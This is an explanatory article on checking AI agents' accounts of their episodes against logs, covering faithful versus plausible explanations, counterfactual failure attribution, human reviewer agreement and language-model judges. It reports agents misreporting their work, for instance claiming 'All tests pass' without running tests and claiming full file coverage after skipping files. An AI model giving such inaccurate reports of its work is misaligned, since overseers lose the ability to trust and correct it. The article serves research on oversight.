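# Checking explanations of an AI agent's behaviour against what it did

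## What an explanation of an episode claims, and what it can be checked against

An AI agent is a program that works on a task by taking actions and responding to the results. Agents that play video games or control robots often learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. Other agents combine a large language model with ordinary software called a harness. The model writes a request, such as to open a file or run a command, and the harness executes it and returns the result to the model as text. This repeats until the model writes a closing message. An episode is one run of an agent on one task, from the first input to the final result.

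During an episode, the software surrounding the agent keeps a log of the agent's actions and the responses it receives. Papers also call this log a transcript, trace or trajectory. The outcome of the episode is separate from what the agent writes about it. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight. The outcome in that case is whether the database contains a reservation.

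An explanation of an episode is an account, given afterwards, of what the agent did and why things turned out as they did. The agent, another model or a person may write it. Developers who give a coding agent a long task seldom follow each action, so they depend on the agent's own report. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real sessions with the session records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports.

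### A refund that went wrong

The following case is an invention, small enough to check by hand. A shop uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes in, and under the shop's current policy 15 euros is due. The log contains seven actions:

1. The agent opens the ticket.
2. It opens the order.
3. It searches the shop's policies.
4. It opens an outdated policy.
5. It calculates the amount.
6. It refunds 20 euros.
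7. It sends the customer an email.

The agent then reports: "I opened the order, read the current policy, verified the amount and issued the refund."

### Claims about actions, causes and reasons

Everything in that report is a claim about what the agent did, so the obvious check is to compare it with the log. "Opened the order" matches action 2. "Read the current policy" conflicts with action 4, provided the log identifies the document and the checker knows which version was in force. "Verified the amount" is harder to judge. The log contains a calculation but no check of the result, so the claim goes beyond the evidence without directly contradicting it. Yang and colleagues make the same distinction in their labels, separating claims that the records contradict from claims whose scope or certainty exceeds what the records establish.

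Real reports fail in much the same way. One agent quoted in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) wrote "All tests pass." Its log contained twelve actions, and the only commands among them were text searches through the test files, so the agent had never run the tests.

The report "Issued the refund" is true but leaves out that the amount was wrong. Omissions of this kind are common. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, and counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. The agent missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Of those incomplete runs, it claimed full coverage in 52.8% and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%. Their test for a false claim of completed work is whether the agent did the work it reported. Applying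 this test doesn't require guessing the agent's intentions or knowing whether the task succeeded, so claims about actions are the easiest to check.

A causal claim connects a step or a condition to the result, as in "The refund was wrong because the agent opened an outdated policy." The log can show that the agent opened the policy, but not that this caused the wrong refund. The claim would be refuted if the agent opened the current policy and still refunded 20 euros, but someone would have to run that episode to find out. Yang and colleagues describe a real case in which checking that an agent had made an edit would not have exposed its false claim about what the edit would do. A user had reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to set up the tables and said these would ensure the tables existed in time. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because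 the agent's routine discarded every instruction it should have passed to the database.

A claim about the reason is about why the agent chose an action, regardless of what the action led to. An example is "The agent opened that policy because it came first in the search results." The log would look identical if the agent had picked the policy because its title resembled the wording of the ticket. The claim can again be tested by making a change, in this case putting another document at the top of the results. If the agent still opens the outdated policy, the policy's position was probably not the reason. Even this evidence is indirect. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) explains that without access to a model's internal computation, nobody can directly determine whether some factor caused a decision, so observable influence has to stand in for it.

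Causes and reasons differ in practice, since the same failing step can have quite different origins inside the agent. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies agents moving through grid worlds described in text, and separately estimates what the agents believed about their situation and which actions they preferred. The results suggest that some failures arise from how an agent turns information into action rather than from a lack of information. The refund agent might have overlooked the date on the policy, or noticed it and carried on. A better search tool could help if the agent overlooked the date, but probably not if it noticed the date and carried on.

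### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. They had single predictions in mind. To be faithful to a whole episode, an explanation must be right about both what the agent did and what caused it. The refund agent's report is unfaithful, but it is plausible because it lists sensible steps in a sensible order and would sound fine to most readers.

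Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should not be part of a test of faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They add that an explanation can help people work better without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer.

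The argument is strongest for reasons, because a reader has nothing to compare the explanation with. It is too strong for claims about actions, because a person with the log can check whether the agent opened a file instead of judging by how the explanation sounds. Checking the log and judging by impression do give different answers. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) had a language model write explanations directly from the logs of question-answering agents, and human evaluators rated 26 of them. The evaluators were satisfied with the completeness of 73%, but for 46% they rejected outright the statement that the explanation was faithful to the log. The gap is wide, though the sample is small and covers only twelve questions.

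A model's explanations of its own behaviour are especially prone to this. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that developers optimise language models for coherent and helpful replies, which makes the models' explanations convincing. The model produces an explanation by the same process as its answer, without information about how it produced the answer. An agent explaining its own episode can reread the log if it is still in its input, and may therefore report its actions correctly, but it has no comparable record of its reasons.

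Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation of a complex model will be faithful in every respect, since any explanation simplifies. They call for rating faithfulness on a scale instead of labelling explanations faithful or unfaithful. One can at least check an agent's report claim by claim. Two of the refund agent's four claims are true, one is false and one lacks support.

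### How a true statement can name the wrong cause

Suppose the customer had asked for 20 euros in the ticket, and the agent would have chosen that amount whichever policy it had open. The explanation "The refund was wrong because the agent opened an outdated policy" would then be mistaken, even though it would still be consistent with the log. The agent did open an outdated policy before the refund, and an outdated policy is a plausible cause of a wrong amount.

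Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that labels based on a finished log cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. They cite a catalogue of 14 types of failure, compiled from 150 logs, whose compilers noted that verification failures were frequent in successful runs too. A reviewer who finds a verification failure in a failed run may therefore have found a real error that did not cause the run to fail. Blaming the last visible error is no safer, because it "confuses detection with cause" (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026). In the refund case, the last visible error could be the email, if it quotes the 20 euros.

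The usual remedy is to define a cause by what would have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces the modern form of this idea to the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1973 analysed causal claims through statements of the form "without event c, event e would not have happened". The standard reading holds everything before c fixed, which matters when two events share a cause. The wrong refund and the wrong figure in the email both come from the calculation, so they occur together. If only the email were corrected and everything before it stayed the same, the customer would still have 20 euros, so the wrong figure in the email did not cause the wrong refund.

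Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned this idea into a definition for systems in which several agents take turns. Write an episode as a sequence of states and actions, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T)$, where $s_t$ is the state of affairs at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action taken there and $T$ is the end. Let $Z(\tau) = 1$ if the episode ends in failure and $Z(\tau) = 0$ if it does not. Now take a mistake that agent $i$ made at step $t$, leave all earlier steps alone, and replace $a_t$ with a correct action $\tilde{a}_t$. This intervention, $\mathcal{I}_{(i,t)}$, yields a modified episode:

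$$\tau^{(i,t)} = \mathcal{I}_{(i,t)}(\tau)$$

An indicator $\Delta$ marks whether the replacement rescued the episode:

$$\Delta_{i,t}(\tau) = Z(\tau)\,\bigl(1 - Z(\tau^{(i,t)})\bigr)$$

The product equals 1 when the original episode failed and the modified one succeeded, and 0 in every other case. Several mistakes may pass this test. Zhang and colleagues collect them in a set $C(\tau)$ and choose the earliest:

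$$C(\tau) = \{(i,t) \mid \Delta_{i,t}(\tau) = 1\}, \qquad (i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t) \in C(\tau)} t$$

"Arg min" means the member of the set with the smallest $t$. $i^*$ is the agent responsible, and $t^*$ is the decisive step. With a single agent, only the step needs to be identified.

In the refund case $Z(\tau) = 1$, because the customer got the wrong amount. Replacing action 6 with a refund of 15 euros trivially brings $Z$ to 0. Replacing action 5 with a correct calculation also brings $Z$ to 0, if the agent pays out what it has calculated. The effect of replacing action 4 with a reading of the current policy depends on where the agent gets its figure, and the log is the same either way. If the agent calculates from the policy it reads, $Z$ falls to 0 and action 4 is the decisive step. If it took the figure from the ticket, replacing action 4 changes nothing and action 5 is the decisive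 step.

In Zhang and colleagues' definition, the actions after the replacement are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". It is more useful to take this to mean that one action is corrected and the agent then carries on by itself. The decisive step is then the earliest one whose correction alone would have turned failure into success. If the later actions were corrected too, as the wording literally implies, the first mistake would nearly always count as decisive, however harmless, because an episode with no mistakes left in it succeeds. Action 4 would count as decisive even where the agent had ignored the policy. Other definitions exist, mainly for failures with several causes and for agents that act differently from one run to the next.

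### What a log leaves out

A language-model agent's log records the text that went into and came out of the model, but not the computation in between. If the log includes the model's written reasoning, that reasoning is also output, and saying that it describes what drove a choice is itself a claim about the reason for that choice.

Much of the input may be missing too. Many logs keep what each agent wrote but omit what it was given: its standing instructions, the part of the history it could see, and any material the harness inserted. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much these omissions reduce a language model's accuracy in finding the source of a failure. The model named the right agent in 62% of cases and the right step in 28% when it had complete logs, compared with 51% and 16% when it had only the outputs. The agent's surroundings also have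 a hidden state, such as the contents of a database at that moment, and Vineis and colleagues concede that their method can explain only behaviour and evidence that the log contains.

Some events never reach the log. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them only the harness writes the record. They kept a second record outside the harness and compared the two. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, rejects any reply that contains several tool calls and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the log lacked calls that the model had made, for this reason or one other. Of 365 unaltered logs from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those were SWE-agent's. The gaps could not be seen from the logs alone, because each log looked complete and orderly. A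 checksum does not reveal such gaps, because it shows only that nobody changed the log after the harness wrote it. When Dai and colleagues made a harness omit or invent entries as it ran, its checksums still verified in all 28 runs.

Most logs in that comparison were sound, so an entry that contradicts a report is good evidence against it. A missing entry is weaker evidence. If the refund agent had also opened the current policy but its harness had failed to record it, even a careful check against the log would wrongly reject the claim "read the current policy".

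## People reviewing recorded episodes

The most direct way to test an explanation is for a person to read the log or watch a replay. Here, "replay" means showing the recorded episode again, as video or transcript, without executing anything, though many papers also use the word for running an episode again. The refund agent's log has only seven actions, so a reviewer would soon notice the outdated policy. It is harder to tell whether that policy caused the wrong refund, because the reviewer has to judge this without running anything.

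### From choosing episodes to a final label

Reviewing only failed episodes is risky. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) studied agents that shop in simulated online marketplaces, some of which steer buyers with devices such as sponsored placement. They drew 200 episodes at random from marketplaces with and without steering. In the failed episodes, the agents had often compared only a few visible products and then said they had searched enough. Agents in successful episodes frequently said this too, so a reviewer who saw only failures could easily have mistaken that statement for a sign of failure.

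The reviewers then need a codebook, which is a list of labels with a rule for applying each. If no suitable codebook exists, someone has to read episodes without one first. In the CAVEAT review, one researcher read some of the episodes this way, noted where the agent departed from the user's request, and turned the notes into a codebook. It covered how the agent represented the user's objective, how it decided to stop searching and how it established the facts it relied on. Good rules settle borderline cases in advance. For the refund agent, a label "outdated source" might mean that the agent opened an outdated document or that it relied on one, and that ambiguity alone could lead two careful reviewers to label action 4 differently. Some entries need no judgement. Li and colleagues used software to extract which products each agent visited and on which results page it stopped.

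Ideally, two or more people label the same episodes without seeing each other's labels, but many reviews don't do this. For example, the researcher who wrote the CAVEAT codebook also labelled all 200 episodes, and a second researcher went over the labels and discussed disagreements with the first. This takes less work than labelling everything twice, but the second person starts from an answer that already looks reasonable, and the procedure doesn't measure how often two people would have agreed independently.

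Reviewers also need a way to record that they are unsure. In *ScienceIDE*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 358 attempts by two agents to repair or complete scientific software. Of the 125 failed attempts, 17 remained unresolved after a second look. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their review, which a language model assisted, was not blinded or independently repeated, and that no domain expert certified the labels. They describe the labels as mechanisms that the evidence supports, not as causes established by experiment.

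Reviewers settle disagreements by vote or discussion. Agreement between them should be calculated from the labels they gave before any discussion, as in *Repair or Resample* (2026), a study of failures in multi-agent systems.

Blinding means hiding information that could sway the reviewers. In *Toward Counterfactual Learning for Selective Re-Examination in Agentic Visual Search*, Chen, Chen and Luximon (2026) used it with agents that look for small details in large images. The researchers labelled points where an agent could either commit to an answer or look again, by comparing the results of both choices. Three expert raters then judged 120 of these decisions without seeing the labels, the correct answers or each other's ratings, and 83.3% of their judgements matched the labels. The raters did see how the episode continued under each choice, which makes the task much easier than working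 out from a single log what the other choice would have led to.

### The Who&When labels and what they cost

The best-documented review of this kind produced Who&When, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues built around their definition of the decisive step. It contains 184 annotation tasks, each based on the log of a failed episode from one of 127 systems of cooperating agents. For each log, the annotators had to name the agent responsible, the decisive step and the reason for the failure.

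Three experts on AI agents labelled the logs in three rounds. In the first, they divided the logs equally, and each expert labelled a share alone, following a written guideline and marking every label as certain or uncertain. In the second, they discussed the uncertain labels until all three agreed. In the third, each expert checked labels that another had made. They discussed any discrepancies and relabelled the log if necessary.

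The three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours annotating the 184 logs, 84.3 hours in all, or about 27 minutes per log. At that rate, a thousand logs would take one person more than eleven working weeks. This average comes mostly from short logs, since 126 of them have between 5 and 10 steps. The other 58, from a general-purpose system called Magentic-One, have up to 130. The experts spent part of their time on checks outside the logs. When an agent had searched the web, they visited the same sites to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

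Even so, each expert marked between 15 and 30% of their labels as uncertain. The labels marked certain are not necessarily more reliable. One person assigned each label, and someone who could see that label checked it later, so agreement between independent readers cannot be calculated over the whole dataset.

The definition of the decisive step is the earliest step whose correction would have rescued the episode, but the experts were told to pick the agent that made the most serious mistake, and then a step by that agent. The most serious mistake can come after a smaller one whose correction would have been enough to rescue the episode. The procedure also included no re-runs, so the labels are expert opinions. Researchers nevertheless use them as the answer key when they test language models as reviewers.

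### Measuring agreement between reviewers

The share of labels on which two reviewers agree can be misleading, because two people who labelled at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two reviewers read 100 failed episodes and note whether the agent failed to verify its result:

| | Reviewer B: yes | Reviewer B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: yes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
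| Reviewer A: no | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 60 = 80 episodes, so the observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.80. Each says yes 30% of the time and no 70% of the time. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of episodes and both would say no in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. The agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is therefore 0.58. Kappa is the part of the possible improvement over chance that the reviewers achieved:

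$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.52$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level. Correcting for chance matters when a label is rare. If two reviewers each said yes to ten of 100 episodes but never to the same one, they would still agree on 80, yet kappa would be about −0.11. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to three or more reviewers. Values from 0.61 upwards are commonly called "substantial".

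Published figures for labelling agent failures vary a great deal. Expert annotators guided the work on MAST, the catalogue of failure types by Cemri and colleagues mentioned earlier. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) reports very high agreement, with a kappa of 0.88. MAST groups failures into problems of system design, misalignment between agents, and failures to verify the result.

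Other teams have found agreement much harder to reach. In *Repair or Resample*, three annotators independently labelled 536 cases and could assign several categories to each. All three chose the same set of categories in 52% of cases, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.574. Agreement was lowest, at 0.374, on the category for repeated or stalled progress, so the researchers wrote an explicit rule for it. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), agreement among four experts was only 0.398 on a category called grounding, whose typical failures include stating counts without confirming them.

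Reviewers can agree more often on where an episode went wrong than on what kind of failure it was. In *Repair or Resample*, all three annotators picked the same point of failure in 74% of cases, and at least two agreed in 96%. These are plain percentages rather than kappa scores, because kappa needs the same labels for every case and each log has its own steps.

Some of the variation in agreement comes from the codebook. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) describes a test in which the same language models labelled the same logs with the same prompts but two codebooks. Their agreement with expert labels was 0.516 with one codebook and 0.682 with the other. The annotators were models, so the result does not carry over directly to people, but it suggests that a higher kappa could come from the codebook rather than from better reviewers.

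Reviewers also find it relatively hard to judge an agent's stated reasoning. In the visual-search study by Chen and colleagues, raters assessed whether the reasoning at a step described what the agent had seen and justified its next action. Their agreement on this question was 0.61 by Krippendorff's alpha, a comparable measure that suits ordered ratings. Their agreement on whether a second look fitted its recorded type was higher, at 0.79.

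### Accuracy and confidence

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, so measuring their accuracy requires episodes with a known right answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that measured accuracy this way, each with twelve participants, using an agent that operates a web browser. The agent's interface, Magentic-UI, lists its actions with summaries and links them to screenshots.

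In the first study, participants supervised the agent while it worked. One task was to calculate what a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent estimated a youth price it could not find, and only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, although the browser showed only two.

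The second study tested three ways of condensing a finished episode. Participants judged whether the agent's answer was correct, with the option of replying that the information was insufficient. They could consult the full log throughout.

| Display | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
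| Text with links to evidence | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each display came with its own three tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the ranking. But with all three displays, participants were better at accepting right answers than at catching wrong ones. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned against confusing plausibility with faithfulness in this way, and the problem was worst with the display that emphasised the process most.

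For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around the checklist. It helped participants find errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but improved their accuracy by only 0.18, which the researchers do not regard as meaningful. Among participants who missed an error, those using the new interface were more confident in the agent's answer than those using the old one, by 0.85 standard deviations.

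Confidence was just as uninformative in a larger experiment by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), *Looks Fine to Me*. In it, 36 people checked an agent's code, which sometimes contained a planted defect. Some defects passed all the supplied tests, and participants resolved such defects in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

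Time spent was a better guide to whether participants had resolved a defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they did and 5.8 when they did not, although some of the difference may be the time it took to repair the code. Beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants also had some sense of how carefully they had checked. Those who resolved one hidden defect and missed another rated themselves, on average, as more thorough on the one they resolved. Review organisers would do better to choose reviewers for their knowledge of the subject than for their familiarity with agents, and to record time and self-rated thoroughness as well as confidence.

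These experiments tested whether people notice a bad result, which is easier than naming the step that caused it. They did not measure how often someone reading a single log picks the step that a re-run would confirm as the cause.

### How reviews go wrong

People who know that something ended badly tend to see earlier decisions as more obviously mistaken than they were at the time. Log reviews are prone to this hindsight bias. The Who&When experts knew that every episode had failed, and their guideline required them to choose a responsible agent even when none had made an obvious mistake. They would therefore have had to blame an agent even if an episode failed because a website lacked the information. Reviewing software can add to the problem. The annotators in *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (2026) had a shortcut to the final stage of an episode,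 which allows a reviewer to see the ending before the decisions that led to it. The size of the bias is unclear because none of these teams had reviewers label the same logs with and without the outcome.

The drawback of hiding the outcome is that people look harder when they know something is wrong. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. A reasonable compromise would be to have reviewers mark every error before they learn the outcome, and judge which errors mattered afterwards.

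Requiring reviewers to name a single cause creates another kind of mistake. Zhang and colleagues' guideline required one agent and one step, although they acknowledge that several agents had erred in many of their logs and that the severity of a mistake can be subtle or even subjective. If the refund agent had both read an outdated policy and made an arithmetic slip, a single label would leave out one of the errors, and a developer who fixed only the labelled one might see the same failure again. Allowing several labels helps, but people still leave some out. The final annotation in *Repair or Resample* contained 123 added category decisions, 86 of them for repeated or stalled progress.

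Reading long logs tires reviewers. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that the log of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. That is roughly 75,000 words of ordinary English, or five hours of reading at 250 words a minute. The paper adds that most of the log has no bearing on a given failure. The relevant part may also be far from the visible problem. In the paper's example, a wrong decision at step 7 shows only at step 50.

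People respond by reading less. Some of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It* (2026) skip or give up on an agent's displayed reasoning because it takes too much time or attention. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* cites interviews with seventeen developers who described their oversight as spot-checking, and a small study in which engineers' engagement declined as a task went on. These findings concern attention rather than accuracy, but they make it unlikely that reviewers treat step 90 as carefully as step 5. Length also affects which logs get reviewed. Zhang and colleagues excluded most of the Magentic-One logs for one of their two sources of questions because the logs were too complex to annotate.

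Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues hoped to arrive at the ground truth by making the experts agree. Discussion removes slips and misreadings, but it cannot remove an error that everyone shares. The visual-search ratings include such errors. Three raters each judged 120 decisions, and about 60 of their 360 judgements contradicted the labels obtained by comparing both choices. If their answers were split roughly evenly, their kappa of 0.73 means that they were divided on about 24 decisions. Even if two of the three had been wrong every time they were divided, that would account for only 48 of the 60 contradictions. On at least a few decisions, all three must have agreed with each other and disagreed with the label.

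Reviewers may also agree on something other than what caused an episode to fail. MAST's high kappa shows that reviewers recognise the same types of failure in a log, but it doesn't show whether those failures made the episode fail.

### Finding causes that nobody had listed

People are good at noticing patterns that no one thought to look for. In the review by Geng and colleagues, the agents made the same edit in nine failed attempts across three tasks, replacing a natural logarithm with a base-10 logarithm in a part of the program unrelated to the assigned faults. The scores alone would have shown only nine failures. By reading the attempts side by side and comparing them with a successful attempt at one of the tasks, the reviewers saw that the agents kept repairing the wrong place. The comparison also showed why the agents' own tests had not caught the mistake. On one task, the tests compared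 repeated runs of the edited program with each other, so they passed whether or not the edit was right.

In CAVEAT, Li and colleagues noticed that agents often restated a user's preferences correctly but later ranked products as if one preference took priority, though the user had given them equal weight. They suspected that word order was responsible, and tested this by running the same shopping tasks with two preferences stated in either order, rather than relying on how often the pattern appeared in the logs. Agents bought whichever inspected product was best on the first-stated preference in 45 of 50 episodes with one order and 41 of 50 with the other.

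## Language models as reviewers, and the simple rules they must beat

Experts needed about 27 minutes per log to label Who&When. A language model can read the same log in seconds, so many teams now use one as a "model judge" to find the responsible agent and the decisive step. The judge receives the task, the log and an instruction, and returns an agent's name, a step number and usually a short reason. Agent accuracy is the share of logs on which the judge names the labelled agent, and step accuracy is the share on which it names the labelled step.

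### Three ways to show a judge the log

Zhang and colleagues tried three procedures on Who&When. In the simplest, the judge receives the whole log at once. In the step-by-step procedure, the judge sees one more step each time and answers whether the decisive error has just occurred, stopping at the first yes. In binary search, the judge decides which half of the log contains the error, then does the same with that half, and so on until one step remains.

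Each procedure has a weakness. A step-by-step judge would probably stop at the refund agent's action 4, where the agent opens the outdated policy, before seeing whether the agent used that policy. A judge with the whole log can see what followed, but has to pick one step out of much more text. In binary search, a wrong first choice permanently rules out the right answer.

The procedures also differ in cost. For a log of 50 steps with 1,000 tokens each, reading the whole log once takes 50,000 tokens. A step-by-step judge that rereads everything so far at each step reads 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,275,000 tokens if it never stops early, or 55,000 if it stops at step 10. Binary search needs about six questions and roughly 100,000 tokens, provided each question includes only the remaining part of the log. At an assumed price of 2 dollars per million input tokens, reading the log once costs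 10 cents, the step-by-step judge costs up to 2.55 dollars, and binary search costs 20 cents. All three cost far less than 27 minutes of an expert's time.

### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that the best average results across several settings were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Judges achieved the first when they saw the whole log and the second when they went through it step by step.

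Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested five recent commercial models on Who&When, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. The models named the right step in 43 to 52% of the short logs and 25 to 39% of the long ones, which came from Magentic-One. Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the long logs but the right step in only 36%. The percentages correspond to about 63 short and 28 long logs, so one long log changes a score by 3.6 points.

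*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of the procedures on more datasets, using GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.5-27B as judges. One dataset, TraceElephant, introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, contains 220 failures with complete inputs and outputs. Another, *Who&When Pro*, contains 12,326 failures produced on purpose. Each repeats the opening steps of a successful episode exactly until an error is inserted, so the step to blame is known.

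The table gives step accuracy, with ranges from the worst to the best of the three judges. The last column gives results for Jin and colleagues' method, ReCast. ReCast runs the log through a language model, takes the model's internal activations at each step, and ranks the steps with a small network trained on labelled failures.

| Logs | Random step | Whole log at once | Step by step | ReCast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
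| Who&When, short | 16% | 22–27% | 30–32% | 45% |
| Who&When, long | 6% | 3–18% | 17–21% | 33% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 13% | 7–15% | 24–29% | 36% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 6% | 4–10% | 11–19% | 27% |
| Who&When Pro | 26% | 21–33% | 60–64% | 91% |

Judges that saw the whole log at once often did little better than random choice. Scores on Who&When Pro are probably high partly because everything before the inserted error comes from a successful episode, so a judge that stops at the first suspicious step will raise few false alarms. ReCast also trained on other logs from the same collection. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) separates failures that arose in ordinary work from planted ones, and a score of 91% should not be assumed for the former.

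It is unclear which procedure is better in general. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, GPT-4o identified the correct step 28% of the time when given the whole log, compared with 17% when going step by step and 13% with binary search. The paper attributes the lower step-by-step score to later inputs growing too long for the model. Longer input limits could explain why newer models do well step by step, but not why they scored only 7 to 15% with the whole log on Captain-Agent logs, where GPT-4o had scored 22 to 29%. The two studies probably differed in their prompts or in how much of each log they supplied.

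Training a model for this task can help a lot. *AgenTracer* describes a model with 8 billion parameters that outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested prompted and trained methods on a different collection. Prompted judges found the step in 18 to 33% of cases, while the two best trained models found it in 53% and 63%. But AgenTracer found it in only 22%, so an advantage on one collection may not carry over to another.

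### Information that helps a judge

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* also tested which parts of a complete log help a judge most. Its best judge without re-runs, which could open individual steps as needed, named the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30% when everything was available. Step accuracy fell to 23% without the descriptions of the agents and the system, and to 19% without the text each agent had received. The paper estimates that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, even a developer could not reliably find the cause from outputs alone, so some of the low scores on that benchmark reflect missing evidence rather than poor judgement.

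Knowing the correct answer to the task also helps the judge. Without it, the same judge's accuracy fell from 66% to 59% in identifying the agent and from 30% to 26% in identifying the step. Letting the judge re-run a few steps to check its hypotheses raised step accuracy by only about three points. These scores should be read alongside the annotators' agreement before discussion, when their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step.

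A judge can also gather its own evidence. *Verifying the Verifiers* presents AutoTriage, a judge that can execute code, run tests and read error messages in an isolated environment. It decides whether a failure came from the agent or from a defect in the task, which is easier than identifying the step that caused the failure. With GPT-5.2 Codex, its kappa with human labels was about 0.83, compared with 0.929 between human annotators.

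Other methods change what the judge reasons about. *DeFA* (2026) first maps how errors spread from step to step. The judge then considers, for each suspected step, whether a correct alternative was available and whether taking it would have made the episode succeed. In the paper's example, an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, a second agent compares two of the rankings at step 16, and step 19 gives the resulting count. The method identifies step 16 as the error, which matches the label. However, the judge only imagines the corrected episode, so its answer is still a judgement based on the log.

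### Why naming the last step can look accurate

A high score doesn't always require reading the log. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a rule that attributes every failure to the last step. On three sets of failed episodes, it was right in 67%, 88% and 96% of cases. A GPT-4o judge that read the logs did worse on all three.

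The episodes come from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline or retail customers and can change records in a database. An episode succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. Some failures are harmful actions, where the agent makes a change that makes the right state impossible to reach. Most failures are omissions, where the agent stops too early, for example by handing the customer over to a human.

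To find the decisive step, Naagarajan and Streif applied the correct changes to a fresh database to obtain the target state. They then checked, at successive points in the episode, whether those changes could still produce that state. The decisive step is the first one after which the changes could no longer do so. This check re-runs database operations but not the agent. The definition by Zhang and colleagues instead requires a mistake whose correction would have rescued the episode.

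When an agent fails by omission, no step makes the failure irreversible. If the refund agent had opened the ticket and the order and then passed the customer to a colleague without paying anything, the shop could still have paid the 15 euros at any time. Every failure in the benchmark must have a step number, so Naagarajan and Streif label the step where the agent gave up. They define this as the hand-off or, if there was none, the last step at which the agent used a tool. This definition puts the label at or near the end of the episode, which is why the last-step rule does so well. In one airline set, 14 of the 34 failures consisted of a single action, so the rule could not have been wrong about them.

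The database check could confirm the decisive step in only 66 (11%) of a larger collection of 596 failures. Naagarajan and Streif also scored simple positional rules on only the 38 confirmed failures from their other sets. The best rule was right in 44% of cases, compared with 42.5% for a random choice of step, which is high because the episodes are short. The estimate is rough with so few cases, but naming the last step no longer had its large advantage.

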